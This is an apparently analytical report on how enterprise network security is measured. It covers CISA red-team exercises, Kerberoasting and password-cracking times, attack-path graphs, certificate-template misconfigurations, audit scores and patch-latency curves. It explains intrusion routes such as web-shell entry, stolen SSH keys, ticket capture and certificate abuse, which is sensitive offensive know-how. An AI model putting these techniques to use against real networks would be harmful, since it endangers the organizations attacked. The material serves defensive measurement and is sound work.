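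The team then searched the organization's internet addresses and found an old, unpatched web service. The server also held a web shell, a small program that lets anyone who finds it run commands. It was probably left over from an earlier program that invited outsiders to report flaws. The organization's security staff had already reported the unpatched service, but its leaders had given the repair a low priority.

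Once inside, the team used a different weakness at almost every stage. The web server's account had more rights than it needed, which gave the team full control of that machine. The machine was connected to a file store with the home folders of hundreds of Linux users. Administrators had switched off one of the store's protections to accommodate several legacy systems, so the team could read every folder. It took 61 private login keys and a file containing a working domain password. The keys included those of two accounts with full control of hundreds of servers.

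The organization had not properly separated its Linux machines from its Windows domain. The red team found an unprotected certificate file in the same file store, which gave it control of a Windows server. That server was set to keep login tickets from every account that connected to it, and the team used it to get the domain controller's own ticket. The team controlled the domain about two weeks after getting in.

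Six of the ten misconfigurations contributed to this result: excess privilege, weak monitoring, missing segmentation, late patching, open file shares and careless storage of credentials. The CISA team never found a way into the network that held the industrial equipment. The defenders also removed the team from all but four of the Linux machines, helped by CISA's having reported the vulnerability as soon as the team got in. Later the two sides agreed that the defenders would stand down and watch so that the exercise could continue.

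In 2023, according to CISA, a red team spent about five months attacking a large federal agency's network and then three months working with the agency's staff. Unlike most organizations in these statistics, the agency did not volunteer, because CISA can test federal agencies without notice. The team entered through a web server that had gone three months without a patch and took over an entire section of machines running Solaris, a version of Unix. It could get no further because it had no password for the Windows domain. For a time, that section resembled Network A from the earlier example, badly compromised but with no working route to the target. CISA thinks an attacker who kept guessing passwords could probably have reached the Windows domain eventually.

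The team got into the Windows side separately, through a phishing email. On an open share, it found a password file left by a former employee, with credentials for several privileged service accounts. Two of the passwords were more than eight years old. Finally, as in Devore's example, the team waited on a server until a domain administrator logged in. The agency's defenders did not detect any of these steps.

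### How fast, and in how many days

Testers publish their times less often than their success rates, and the times they publish tend to be their fastest. Positive Technologies' fastest time in 2023 was one day, and TechRadar's headline about the older tests gave 30 minutes. Both times cover only getting into the local network from outside, not taking control of the domain.

A firm's record time also depends on how many networks it tested. If one network in ten can be taken over within a day, a firm that tests thirty has a 96 percent chance of taking over at least one that quickly, even though the typical network could take weeks.

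The two-week time from CISA's exercise is better documented, but it is a single case, and the red team was trying to stay hidden. A tester at Harrow, with a laptop, an account and no need for secrecy, would expect to be faster, but has only five days. If the tester has a one in five chance of finding a route each day, a five-day test succeeds $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67 percent, of the time, and a ten-day test on the same network succeeds 89 percent of the time.

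A short contract also distorts the average time to domain administrator. If a firm averages only its successful tests, it leaves out the slower networks, where the tester ran out of days. A fair average would have to include those networks as "more than five days".

### Why the rates differ so much

CISA ran two red-team exercises at the same time, one at a government organization and one at a water organization, which it calls Organization A and Organization B. The exercises show how much a test's result depends on the definition of success. Both organizations had asked for the test (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*).

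*CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that at Organization A, the red team found a web application with default credentials, sent phishing emails from an internal address and gained access to four workstations. It then took over the domain using a default setting and a badly configured certificate template. Boboila and colleagues planted the same kind of template weakness in their ranges, and this case is evidence from outside SpecterOps' own clients that it occurs in real networks. In the cloud, the team found access keys that never expired and applications that could read everybody's email. It used them to read the security team's messages and check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion.

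Thousands of false alarms had buried the real alerts. When one alert concerned a server the red team was using, the defenders could not work out who owned the server and dismissed the alert.

At Organization B, three users clicked on a phishing link, and the defenders isolated their workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The exercise would have ended there, so insiders gave the red team a machine equivalent to the ones it had lost. From that machine, the red team took over the domain too, using a service account's password left readable in a configuration file.

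*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) quotes CISA's summary that the red team achieved full domain compromise in both environments. That is a 100 percent success rate for a test of the inside of the network. The rate is 50 percent for a test of whether an intruder from the internet could take over the domain undisturbed, because Organization B does not count as a success on that measure.

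The choice between a program and a person matters as much. Underhill reports that security products in Picus's 2026 simulations blocked 37 percent of the actions that followed a successful login. Say that a takeover needs three actions in a row, each with that chance of being stopped. A program that tries every action once gets through

$$(1 - 0.37)^3 \approx 0.25,$$

or 25 percent of the time. A human tester who meets a block will usually try something else. With one alternative for each action, the tester is stopped only when both attempts fail, and gets through

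$$(1 - 0.37^2)^3 \approx 0.64,$$

or 64 percent of the time. With two alternatives it is 86 percent.

This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true, because a product that catches one technique often catches similar ones. But a good tester also picks actions that the products tend to miss. According to Underhill, the products stopped about 90 percent of attempts to move between machines by one conspicuous method but only about 10 percent of quiet searching and collecting. An AI agent that changes its approach after a failure is more like a human tester in this respect, so simulation rates probably understate what such an agent could do.

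Picus's customers may also have stronger networks than average, because they have bought a product for finding gaps in their defenses and can run it every week. Positive Technologies' clients include some that had never had a penetration test before. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the choice of clients raises or lowers the rates.

### What a test leaves unknown

A successful test proves that a tester could find at least one route in the time allowed, but not how many routes exist. In the three-month exercise, CISA's team saw 42 servers and other machines, apart from the domain controllers, with the risky ticket-keeping setting. Compromising any of them could have led to greater control of the domain, and the team needed only one. A table of test results would have counted the takeover as one success even if only two machines had the setting.

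Some testers count the ways into a network, and Positive Technologies found up to 13 at a single company in its older external tests. One tester's count is a minimum, and estimating the total requires comparing the findings of two testers. Suppose one tester finds four routes at Harrow and a second, working separately, finds five, including two that the first also found. The second tester found half of the first one's routes, so a reasonable guess is that the second tester's five routes are about half of the total, which would be ten. This estimate is likely to be low, because both testers tend to find the easy routes. The professionals on Lin and colleagues' university network seldom found the same vulnerabilities, which suggests that many more were still there.

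How much safer Harrow becomes by changing the backup program's password depends on how many routes to a takeover its network had. If that password was the only route, Harrow is much safer. If there were twenty, nineteen remain open to an intruder, and the next tester will probably take over the domain again. Testers can therefore take over a company's network two years in a row whether it fixed nothing or fixed everything in the first report.

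A failed test is even harder to interpret, because the tester may have run out of time, been stopped by defenders who happened to be watching, or been barred from the weakest machine. Harrow's testers were not allowed to test its payroll machine, which a real intruder could attack. Contracts also tend to limit tests to the organization itself. In the federal exercise, the red team used the agency's links with partner organizations to enter one partner's network and, through it, a second's. CISA notes that regular assessments rarely test such paths, because different parties own the networks and legal agreements hinder testing.

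## Audits of directories and passwords

A tester who has reached a domain administrator account has little reason to look for other ways to reach it. An auditor starts with more access and reads the directory's whole configuration, by hand or with a program, to list every account, group, permission and setting that matches a known weakness. At Harrow Fittings, an auditor might find that 6 of 14 service accounts have passwords more than ten years old. The total matters as much as the count, because it gives a proportion that Harrow can compare with another company's.

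An audit lists conditions that an attacker could use, but it doesn't prove that an attack would work, because a firewall may separate the machines involved or a defender may be watching. An audit also covers only what the auditor reads. In the earlier example of Network C, the spreadsheet with a password in it is not in the directory, so a directory audit would miss it, though a patient tester might find it. The directory also doesn't record whether a password is strong, so the auditor has to test that by trying to guess it.

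### Guessing a service account's password

When an employee's computer connects to a service such as Harrow's backup program, it requests a ticket for that service from the domain controller. The domain controller encrypts part of the ticket with a key made from the service account's password, so that only the service can read it. It does not check whether the employee is allowed to use the service, because the service checks that later. Any ordinary account can therefore collect tickets for service accounts across the domain, including the most privileged ones.

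In an attack testers call Kerberoasting, an intruder takes tickets issued by the Kerberos login system and tries to crack them elsewhere. The intruder makes a key from each guessed password and tests it on the ticket. These guesses cause no failed logins on the domain controller, so it never locks the account. Maes wrote in 2024 that the technique was just over ten years old, and that service accounts often still had passwords that were easy to guess or never changed.

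The time this takes depends on how many passwords the intruder has to try and how long each guess takes. With the older cipher, RC4, Windows makes the key by putting the password once through a fast scrambling function. With the newer one, AES, it mixes in the account's name and repeats the scrambling 4,096 times. As round numbers, assume that an intruder's machine can make a billion guesses per second against RC4 and a million against AES. For random passwords drawn from the 95 characters on a keyboard, trying every possibility takes this long:

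| Length | Possible passwords | With RC4 | With AES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $7.0 \times 10^{13}$ | 19 hours | 2.2 years |
| 8 | $6.6 \times 10^{15}$ | 77 days | 210 years |
| 10 | $6.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 1,900 years | 1.9 million years |
| 12 | $5.4 \times 10^{23}$ | 17 million years | 17 billion years |

Each extra random character multiplies the cracking time by 95, and moving from RC4 to AES multiplies it by 1,000. The change of cipher therefore has the same effect as adding about one and a half characters ($\log 1000 / \log 95 \approx 1.5$).

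Few people choose random passwords, though. Maes lists the company's name or a season, followed by the year, as patterns that still work. When a policy demands a capital letter, a digit and a symbol, most people put the capital first and the other two at the end. An intruder can take ten million words and names and add a hundred common endings to each to get a billion guesses. The machine can try them all in one second with RC4 and in 17 minutes with AES, so it cracks a password like "Harrow2009!" either way. AES helps most with passwords of middling strength. Trying ten trillion guesses takes under three hours with RC4 and 116 days with AES.

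### Where the retirement of RC4 stands

Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026) describes how the company withdrew RC4 as a default in three steps during 2026. The Windows updates of January 13 added warnings for administrators whose systems still depended on RC4. From April 14, updated domain controllers assumed AES for any service account without its own encryption setting, but administrators could still switch back. The July updates removed that option, and Microsoft's July 14 notice, *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026), describes this phase as completing the transition.

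RC4 persists because administrators can still allow it explicitly. Microsoft recommends allowing it for a single service account when a service cannot handle AES tickets. As a last resort, administrators can allow it for the whole domain, but Microsoft warns that this leaves every account vulnerable. With the domain-wide setting, the domain controller logs a warning each time its ticket service starts, but it never blocks RC4. Microsoft's list of affected systems begins with Windows Server 2012, so older domain controllers keep their old behavior, as do newer ones that nobody updates.

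Old networks are the most likely to end up with exceptions that allow RC4. If Harrow's backup account still has its 2004 password, the directory holds no AES key for it, because Windows domains only started creating those keys with Server 2008. After the July update, the domain controller no longer issues tickets for the account, and whatever depends on them stops working. The proper fix is to set a new password, which creates the missing key, but an administrator who doesn't know where else the old password is stored may prefer to allow RC4 for that account. Counts of exposed service accounts from before July 2026 probably overstate the problem today, though less so for networks like Harrow's.

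### Counting weak passwords

In January 2023 the inspector general of the US Department of the Interior published an audit of passwords across the department. The inspectors took the hashed passwords of 85,944 active accounts from the department's directories and tried to guess the originals. They recovered 18,174, or 21 percent, including the passwords of 288 accounts with elevated privileges and 362 accounts of senior government employees. They guessed the passwords of 16 percent of the accounts in the first 90 minutes.

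The most common password was "Password-1234", used on 478 accounts. It has thirteen characters, including a capital letter, digits and a symbol. By the arithmetic above, a random password of that length would take more than a billion years to crack, even with RC4.

This is some of the best evidence on weak passwords in any large organization, because the inspectors tested every active account, the department had not hired them, and they had no product to sell. But it describes one department at one time. The 21 percent measures how people choose passwords. An intruder who had compromised only an ordinary laptop could not repeat the test, because copying all the stored passwords normally requires control of the domain. At that stage, the intruder would have only the service accounts' tickets to crack.

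A higher figure comes from Picus Security's simulations. According to TechRound (2025), they cracked at least one password in 46 percent of the tested environments in 2025, up from 25 percent in 2024. "At least one" makes this a very different measure. If only 1 percent of passwords are guessable and a simulation tries 60 of them, it will crack at least one

$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 0.45,$$

or 45 percent of the time. At the Interior Department's rate, trying three would be enough to succeed half the time. The near doubling between the two years could mean that passwords got worse, or that the simulations collected more of them.

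### Attack-path graphs

An auditor can also join separate findings into attack paths by drawing a graph whose points, called nodes, are accounts, groups and computers. A link runs from one node to another when somebody who controls the first can get control of the second. An account has a link to every computer on which it has administrator rights, and a computer has a link to every account logged in to it, as the file server did in Devore's example.

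Here are six nodes from Harrow's network: the account of Priya, a salesperson; the All Staff group; the print server; the account of Marek, a domain administrator; the backup program's service account; and the Domain Admins group.

| From | To | Why the link exists |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's account | All Staff | Priya is a member |
| All Staff | print server | somebody gave the group administrator rights in 2011 so that people could install printers |
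| print server | Marek's account | Marek logs in there to clear stuck print jobs |
| Marek's account | Domain Admins | Marek is a member |
| All Staff | backup account | any user can request its ticket, and its password is guessable |
| backup account | Domain Admins | a contractor put it there |

Priya has two paths to Domain Admins, one with four links and one with three. Closing either path leaves the other open, so Harrow needs to cut one link on each.

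All 177 employees outside the IT team belong to All Staff, so each has the same two paths, for a total of 354. Two changes would close all of them. A few links can create this many paths because a group gathers hundreds of accounts into one node, and a careless administrator login at the other end exposes a powerful credential. All the paths pass through the few links in between, which auditors call choke points.

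A directory tool can read five of these links from the directory and the computers, but not the link from All Staff to the backup account, which exists only because the password is weak. Harrow needs the graph and the password audit to see both paths.

Mapping a company this way goes back to *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009). Researchers had drawn attack graphs before, but as far as the three knew, nobody had measured what an intruder could reach in a large enterprise by collecting other people's logins, which they called an identity snowball attack. The organization they studied had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups, with about 4.5 million links between them. They collected the login data over eight and a half days in March 2007.

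The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those that somebody had logged in to, and calculated which other machines an intruder could take over from each. From 981 of them, the intruder could take over more than 1,000 others. This calculation ignored the time of each login, which amounts to assuming that everyone would log in to the same machines again, and so favors the intruder. They therefore also tried assuming that no login ever recurs and that credentials vanish immediately after use. From the median starting machine, the intruder still reached more than 700 machines in a day and over 1,000 within four days. Neither calculation allowed for firewalls, which might have stopped some of the steps.

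The researchers' program then proposed links to remove. In the first round, the researchers accepted 78 changes. Nine took administrator rights away from huge groups, and 69 concerned automated scripts that logged in to many machines with a powerful account. The network had millions of links, but these changes cut the number of dangerous starting machines from 981 to 453. After ten rounds and 1,745 changes, 41 remained.

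Simpler rules did much worse than the researchers' own program. The researchers ranked groups by number of members multiplied by number of machines controlled, then removed the administrator rights of 167 groups, seven more than the program had picked over its ten rounds. This left 503 dangerous machines. An audit that counted only the excessive permissions removed would have rated the two efforts about equal.

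### What share of users has a path

SpecterOps' BloodHound, first released in 2016, draws graphs like these for Active Directory. SpecterOps' *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (2025) reports, for example, that such graphs showed every ordinary user to be an administrator on every workstation in some clients' networks. This had sometimes been the case for years, and nobody noticed because the users never used those rights.

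The firm's best-known figures appear in *The Risk of Identity Attack Paths*, a Cyber Defense Magazine article by Jared Atkinson, the firm's chief strategist. On average, more than 70 percent of the users in a domain have at least one path to the accounts and systems that control everything else. SpecterOps (2025) repeats the figure in a sales datasheet. Atkinson doesn't give the number of organizations behind it, but he mentions an analysis of 2 billion exploitable relationships and an average of 3.5 million per environment. If both numbers come from the same data, the analysis covered about 570 environments. The average environment has 130,000 accounts, computers and other resources, so these figures are weak evidence about companies the size of Harrow.

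The average may also describe few actual networks. At Harrow, every ordinary user has a path until somebody removes two particular links, and then none does. Seven networks at 100 percent and three at zero would average 70 percent, although none of the ten is near 70. Large networks have many groups and would fall in between, but their shares can also jump when one permission changes.

According to Atkinson, fixing 0.02 percent of misconfigurations, or about 700 links in an average environment, would prevent most attacks. This fits what Dunagan and colleagues found with a different method. Atkinson also reports that closing one choke point cuts 17,000 paths, but this figure is less informative because the number of paths can grow without any new weakness. If Harrow hired twenty salespeople, for example, it would have 40 more paths but the same weaknesses.

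SpecterOps illustrates how fast paths multiply with the example of cities that all have roads to one another. Three cities allow 6 routes that visit each city once, and ten allow more than 3.6 million. Real directories have far fewer connections for their size. In the *Heat-ray* network of some 350,000 nodes, each node had links to about 13 others on average.

The datasheet also states that 95 percent of Fortune 1000 companies have attack paths. According to Atkinson's article, about 95 percent of enterprises use Active Directory, and 100 percent of environments have an attack path. The datasheet's figure may just be the product of these two percentages.

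Trends are difficult to read from graphs like these because BloodHound itself changes. The first version covered only Active Directory and a limited set of relationships. Later versions added certificate services, Microsoft's cloud directory and the connections between cloud and on-premises systems, so a newer version can find more paths in a network that has not changed. New disclosures can also reveal paths that already existed. In July 2024, Microsoft disclosed that VMware's ESXi software, which runs virtual machines, gave full control to any domain group named "ESX Admins", whoever had created it. In several networks, SpecterOps found paths to that group from every user who could log in, but an auditor in 2023 would have seen an unremarkable group with a few members.

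Audits also change the networks they measure. SpecterOps (2026) commissioned a survey in which 35 percent of organizations said they had fully implemented a program for finding and closing attack paths, up from 21 percent a year before. Organizations can mean different things by "fully implemented", but if the rise is real, the older averages are too high for a growing share of them.

### Certificate misconfigurations

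An open template in Active Directory's certificate service, like the one in Boboila and colleagues' ranges, lets anyone allowed to use it become a domain administrator in one step, unless a manager has to approve each request. That can include everyone in the company.

Two SpecterOps researchers, Lee Christensen and Will Schroeder, brought these faults to wide attention in 2021. PortSwigger's *Misconfigurations in most Active Directory environments create serious security holes, researchers find* quotes them as saying that "almost every" Active Directory installation they had looked at in a decade had "some kind of misconfiguration issue". This is a much weaker claim than that almost every company has an exploitable certificate template.

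Maes still regularly found two certificate faults in 2024. One is the open template. The other is an optional web page for requesting certificates, whose default settings make it insecure as soon as an administrator turns it on. The page accepts an old login method without encryption, so an intruder who tricks a computer into logging in to the wrong place can pass that login on to the page and receive a certificate in the computer's name.

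SpecterOps' *RTFM* (2026), on vendor manuals whose instructions create attack paths, reports that certificate misconfigurations were still common among the company's clients in March 2026. At one client, a highly respected consulting firm had introduced a critical misconfiguration. Microsoft has added a warning about the setting, but SpecterOps thinks the message does not convey that the setting can let any logged-in user become a domain administrator within seconds.

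Atkinson's article, the only source to give a percentage, reports that certificate faults let more than half of users, on average, take over the organization in a single attack. It gives no sample for this figure either. The average could come from half the networks having one faulty certificate template open to everyone. Testers from several firms agree that the faults are common, and CISA's red team used one at Organization A, but their accounts don't give the share of networks affected.

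### Scores from free audit tools

Administrators can run many directory audits themselves with free tools. Purple Knight, from the security firm Semperis, checks a directory for more than 185 signs of weakness and gives it a percentage score. Administrators use it to track progress, prepare for mergers and look for remaining holes after an attack. One user, at a manufacturer with about 600 employees, told Semperis that the company's Active Directory is "what we call a historical building". PingCastle is a free alternative, and BloodHound has a free edition. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI audits the directories of public bodies and critical operators, and publishes its list of checks.

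The average first score in Semperis' *2025 Purple Knight Report* (2025) was 61 percent, down from 72 two years earlier. Semperis (2022) reported an average of 68. The lowest-scoring category in 2025 was directory infrastructure, which includes certificate services. Jake Hildreth, a consultant at Semperis, said there was "always a finding about certificates" in the directories Hildreth had reviewed with Purple Knight, though not every finding allows a takeover.

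For the 2025 assessment, Semperis invited nearly 100 experienced users of a security tool to report their own scores in an online survey, and gave each one who finished a $50 gift card. Harme (2025), in *Mid-size firms, government trail in hybrid identity security*, wrote that the assessment used data from more than 45,000 organizations, but that is roughly how many times the tool has been downloaded. The invited users chose a security tool and kept using it, so their directories may be better than most, or worse, since some people start using the tool after an attack.

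The 11-point fall since 2023 is hard to interpret because different people may have answered and the tool may have become stricter. In 2022 the score covered five categories of Active Directory security, while the 2025 report also covers Microsoft's cloud directory and Okta, another login service. In the 2025 survey, 79 percent of respondents said they were only somewhat familiar, or not at all familiar, with good practice for Microsoft's cloud directory. Users also reported that following the tool's advice raised their scores by 21 points on average, so one network's score can change a lot.

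Even an accurate average score would not show how much control an attacker could gain. If a tool gave equal weight to 185 checks, a company that failed only the one for open certificate templates would score 99 percent, even though any employee could take over its domain. A company that failed 72 checks, none of which gave access to anything important, would score 61 percent. Pass-or-fail checks also discard the counts that made the audit valuable, since one service account with a very old password lowers the score as much as forty would.

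PingCastle and ANSSI avoid the first problem by grading on the worst result. PingCastle's overall risk score is the highest of its four partial scores, and ANSSI's five-level scale keeps a directory at the bottom level until its owner fixes every fault of the most serious kind. The company with the open template would get a poor rating on either scale.

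## Software inventories and patch records: unsupported and unpatched systems

A directory audit at Harrow Fittings would find the payroll machine's account and Windows version, but not which security fixes are installed. Printers, firewalls and many Linux servers may not appear in the directory at all. To learn how old and how well patched its network is, a company needs an inventory of its devices and their software. Firms that sell inventory tools pool their customers' data and publish the averages.

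### Agents and network discovery

An agent is a small program that reports the exact software versions and updates on the computer it runs on, but not on any other. Printers and most firewalls can't run one. At Harrow, the agent's maker has dropped support for the payroll machine's old version of Windows, and nobody installed agents on the servers that came with the competitor. Agents can also break. Security Boulevard's *Absolute Security* (2026) reports, from data on millions of devices, that security software on company PCs fails to protect them almost 21 percent of the time. That figure covers security products, but inventory agents presumably fail for some of the same reasons.

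Network discovery works from outside the machines. A program sends requests to every address on the network and identifies each device from its reply. It finds forgotten devices, but it often has to guess their software versions because a reply may reveal the product without the exact release.

Suppose 20 of Harrow's 250 devices, or 8 percent, are out of support. Agents run on 190 devices, mostly newer ones, and report 4 as out of support, or 2.1 percent. Discovery finds 245 devices but can identify the version of only 200, of which 14, or 7 percent, are out of support. If the tool treats the other 45 as supported, the figure falls to 5.7 percent.

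runZero's *Undead by design*, a study by a firm whose tool relies on network discovery, makes the last of these choices and presumes that a device is supported when it can't tell. Customers also decide which networks to include, and most start with production and office machines. The firm's figures are therefore probably too low for its own customers, who may or may not resemble other companies.

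### How many systems have lost support

runZero studied about 8 million devices at a few hundred US companies from July to September 2025. It found that 8.56 percent ran an operating system past some end-of-support date. But makers often go on issuing security fixes for a few years after they stop adding features, and only 5 percent of the devices were past that point too. That smaller share matches the meaning of "end-of-life" used here. At Harrow, it would be about 12 devices.

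Microsoft stopped supporting most editions of Windows 10 on October 14, 2025, and runZero expected the 5 percent to rise to about 16 percent. A month later, *Healthcare faces highest cyber risks as Windows 10 hits EOL* (Knowles, 2025) gave a figure of 18.6 percent of enterprise systems.

Since then, many companies have moved to Windows 11. *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11* (Libeer, 2026) uses data from tens of thousands of customer sites of Lansweeper, another inventory firm. It reports that Windows 10 ran on 16.9 percent of their Windows client computers in July 2026, down from between 40 and 50 percent when support ended. Together, the end-of-life versions (Windows 10, 8.1, 7 and XP) ran on 18.7 percent of Windows devices. Knowles's 18.6 percent appears to cover systems of every kind, not only Windows, so the similar figures don't show that nothing has changed.

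Some of these Windows 10 machines still get fixes. Companies can buy extended updates from Microsoft for up to three years, at $61 per device for the first year, with the price doubling each year after that, according to SecurityWeek. If Harrow has 40 Windows 10 computers, keeping them patched for three years would cost $17,080. Libeer points to the cheaper consumer program as a stopgap, but Microsoft does not offer it for computers in an Active Directory domain, which includes most office machines. A few long-term editions of Windows 10 also remain in support. Libeer's 16.9 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of those customers' client computers that run Windows 10 without fixes.

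Less is known about servers and network equipment. Palo Alto Networks found in 2025 that 26 percent of Linux systems ran end-of-life versions, compared with 8 percent of Windows systems. In 2024, the end-of-life systems runZero saw most often were Windows Server 2012 R2 and Ubuntu 14.04, and it also considered old network devices and old copies of VMware's ESXi a serious concern. It estimated that devices IT departments often do not manage and rarely update made up 19 percent of enterprise networks, and statistics from software agents would miss most of these devices.

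Windows Server 2016, one of the two Windows Server versions in the GOAD lab, will get its last free security update on January 12, 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft extends security patching for three Windows products at a price*.

Old systems have many known flaws. Libeer reports an average of 1,903 of them on a Windows 10 device and 652 on a Windows 11 device. Attackers are known to have used 2.4 percent of the Windows 10 flaws, or about 46 per device. As with the payroll machine in Network A, these counts are a poor guide to how far an intruder could get.

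### Why old systems stay

Harrow keeps its payroll machine because one program depends on it. Dochy told Computer Weekly that a hospital's operating system is often tied to a certified medical device, and that changing it can force the device through regulatory approval again. In retail, warranty terms may require a particular version of the operating system. Industrial operators have the same problem on a larger scale. Libeer cites a survey in which six in ten European operators said that old versions of Windows made up at least half of their industrial systems.

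Hardware rarely explains why devices still run Windows 10. Only 2.8 percent of the Windows 10 devices in Libeer's data fail to meet the requirements of Windows 11, and the figure is 1.1 percent in healthcare, which has one of the highest shares of Windows 10. Libeer concludes that healthcare's problem is that it has not migrated yet. But a medical scanner can meet the requirements and still need months of paperwork before anyone may upgrade it, so the data can't separate neglect from certification delays.

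Cost and lost knowledge are harder to count. When the person who set up a server leaves and nobody else knows what depends on it, leaving it running is the safest choice for the careers of the remaining staff. Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners, lists unclear ownership among the reasons known flaws stay open for a year.

The UK's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that government departments had at least 228 legacy systems as of March 2024, and that the government did not know how vulnerable they were to attack. In July 2025, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified the 11 federal legacy systems most in need of modernization. Eight used outdated programming languages, seven were running with known vulnerabilities, and only four had unsupported hardware or software. Not all legacy systems are end-of-life, so counts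 of the two aren't interchangeable.

In November 2026, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), blamed underspending for organizations keeping end-of-life systems running and putting off upgrades. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes his prepared speech as saying that "we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap". Horne worries that AI lets attackers find and exploit these old weaknesses on a much larger scale, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) calls for urgent investment. The NCSC's view of the causes deserves weight because it handles serious incidents across the country, but the warning gives no figure for how common such systems are. Martin adds that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of newly found flaws.

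### Patch latency as a survival curve

A supported system can also be open to attack if nobody installs its fixes. Patch latency is the time between a fix's release and its installation. Latency varies between machines, so the clearest way to describe a company's patching is a survival curve, which shows the share of affected machines still unpatched after a given number of days.

Many companies report a single number, such as the median time to patch. Suppose two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, each have 200 machines with the same flaw.

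| Days since the fix came out | Unpatched at Alder | Unpatched at Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 0 | 50 |
| 90 | 0 | 30 |
| 365 | 0 | 18 |

Both companies have a median of 10 days. An intruder who arrives on day 60 finds nothing at Alder and at least 30 open machines at Birch. Even after a year, an intruder who can reach 20 of Birch's machines, each with a 9 percent chance of being unpatched, finds at least one open machine

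$$1 - 0.91^{20} \approx 0.85,$$

or 85 percent of the time.

Birch's median can look even better than Alder's if its managers leave out the 18 neglected machines. The middle one of the 182 patched machines got its fix on or before day 10. A company that calculates its median this way could improve it by giving up on patching its worst machines.

### Measured curves

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) has the largest published curve, based on more than a billion records from over 10,000 organizations. Each record is one flaw on one machine. All the flaws are in CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which also supplied some of FakeCorp's weaknesses. Time is measured from when CISA adds a flaw to the catalog.

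| Days since CISA listed the flaw | Still open, Nov. 2021–Oct. 2022 | Still open, Nov. 2023–Oct. 2024 | Still open, Nov. 2024–Oct. 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

In the most recent year, about a third of the flaws were still open after a month, a fifth after three months and a tenth after a year. Companies have most reason to fix these flaws, so ordinary flaws probably stay open longer. CISA may also list a flaw weeks after the fix comes out, so the fix has often been available for longer than the table shows.

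The figures for a single year are less reliable than their decimals imply. The table puts the share still open after 90 days in 2025 at 20.6 percent, but elsewhere in the same document Qualys puts it at 11.9 percent. Qualys says the two parts may differ slightly because they use different twelve-month periods, but this difference is large.

The figure of 9 percent still open after a year may be too high. Qualys published the table in May 2026, so it could have tracked a flaw listed in October 2025 for seven months at most. Yet 9 percent of that year's 527.3 million records is about 47 million, almost exactly the number still open when Qualys stopped counting. Some flaws counted as open after a year must therefore have been open for less than a year, and companies may have fixed them since. Qualys warns that short observation makes the end of the curve look slightly better than it is, but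 here it seems to make it look worse. Part of the rise from 5.1 to 9 percent may come from the shorter observation period.

Abbasi (2026), writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attributes the worsening to the number of records, which grew 78 percent in a year while the median time from detecting a flaw to fixing it stayed at 9 days. Abbasi concludes that staff worked as fast as before but had too much to do, and that companies need automated patching, which Qualys sells. Growing workload is a plausible cause. But the 9-day median covers only fixed flaws, like the median that leaves out Birch's 18 machines, so it can't show that companies kept up their pace on the rest.

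Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that in 2025, organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalog, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. According to CyberScoop, the data covered more than 13,000 organizations.

Qualys, which supplied data to Verizon, reports 91 percent of records closed, while Verizon reports 26 percent of flaws fully fixed. The figures probably differ because Qualys counts machines, while Verizon appears to count a flaw as fixed only when an organization has dealt with it everywhere. If each machine has a 91 percent chance of getting its fix, independently of the others, an organization with 14 affected machines fixes all of them $0.91^{14}$, or 27 percent, of the time. Verizon's measure is more relevant to an attacker who needs only one open machine. If organizations never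 fully fixed 74 percent of the flaws, the 43-day median can only describe the minority they did finish, because the middle flaw has no fixing time.

Tenable, another maker of scanners, also follows each flaw until a company fixes it for the last time. By that measure, 73 percent of flaws were still present after 30 days and about 54 percent after 120. Its curve covers flaws of all kinds, including many that no attacker has ever used. It leaves out flaws that a company never fixed, and would fall more slowly if it included them.

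These averages combine kinds of machine with very different patching times. For laptops and desktops, Qualys finds medians consistently under 14 days, even for flaws with millions of records, because companies patch them automatically. Servers and network equipment take longer because companies have to schedule downtime and check afterwards that everything still works. The median was 116 days for a flaw in Veeam's backup software, 125 for one in the application server WebLogic and 232 for one in Cisco's network device software. Companies do somewhat better with internet-facing equipment. According to SecurityWeek's coverage of Verizon's 2025 edition, organizations had fully fixed about 54 percent of the flaws in such devices, with a median of 32 days. Inside the network, old flaws are therefore more likely to be found on backup servers than on laptops.

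A curve for one flaw also doesn't show whether the same machines are late every time. In Verizon's data, the median organization had 50 percent more flaws from the catalog to fix than the year before. CyberScoop gives the earlier number as 11, which makes the new one about 16. Suppose each of the 16 stays open on 9 percent of machines. If these are always the same machines, 91 percent of machines have none of the flaws. If they are a random 9 percent for each flaw, $1 - 0.91^{16}$, or 78 percent, of machines have at least one. Real networks lie somewhere in between, probably nearer the first case, since a server that misses one patch tends to miss the next. The share of machines with at least one open flaw could therefore differ several times over between two companies with identical curves.

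### How fast attackers arrive

A 2015 study by Nappa and colleagues covered ten desktop programs on 8.4 million computers over five years. For the median flaw, at most 14 percent of the vulnerable computers had been patched by the time an exploit (a working attack on the flaw) became available.

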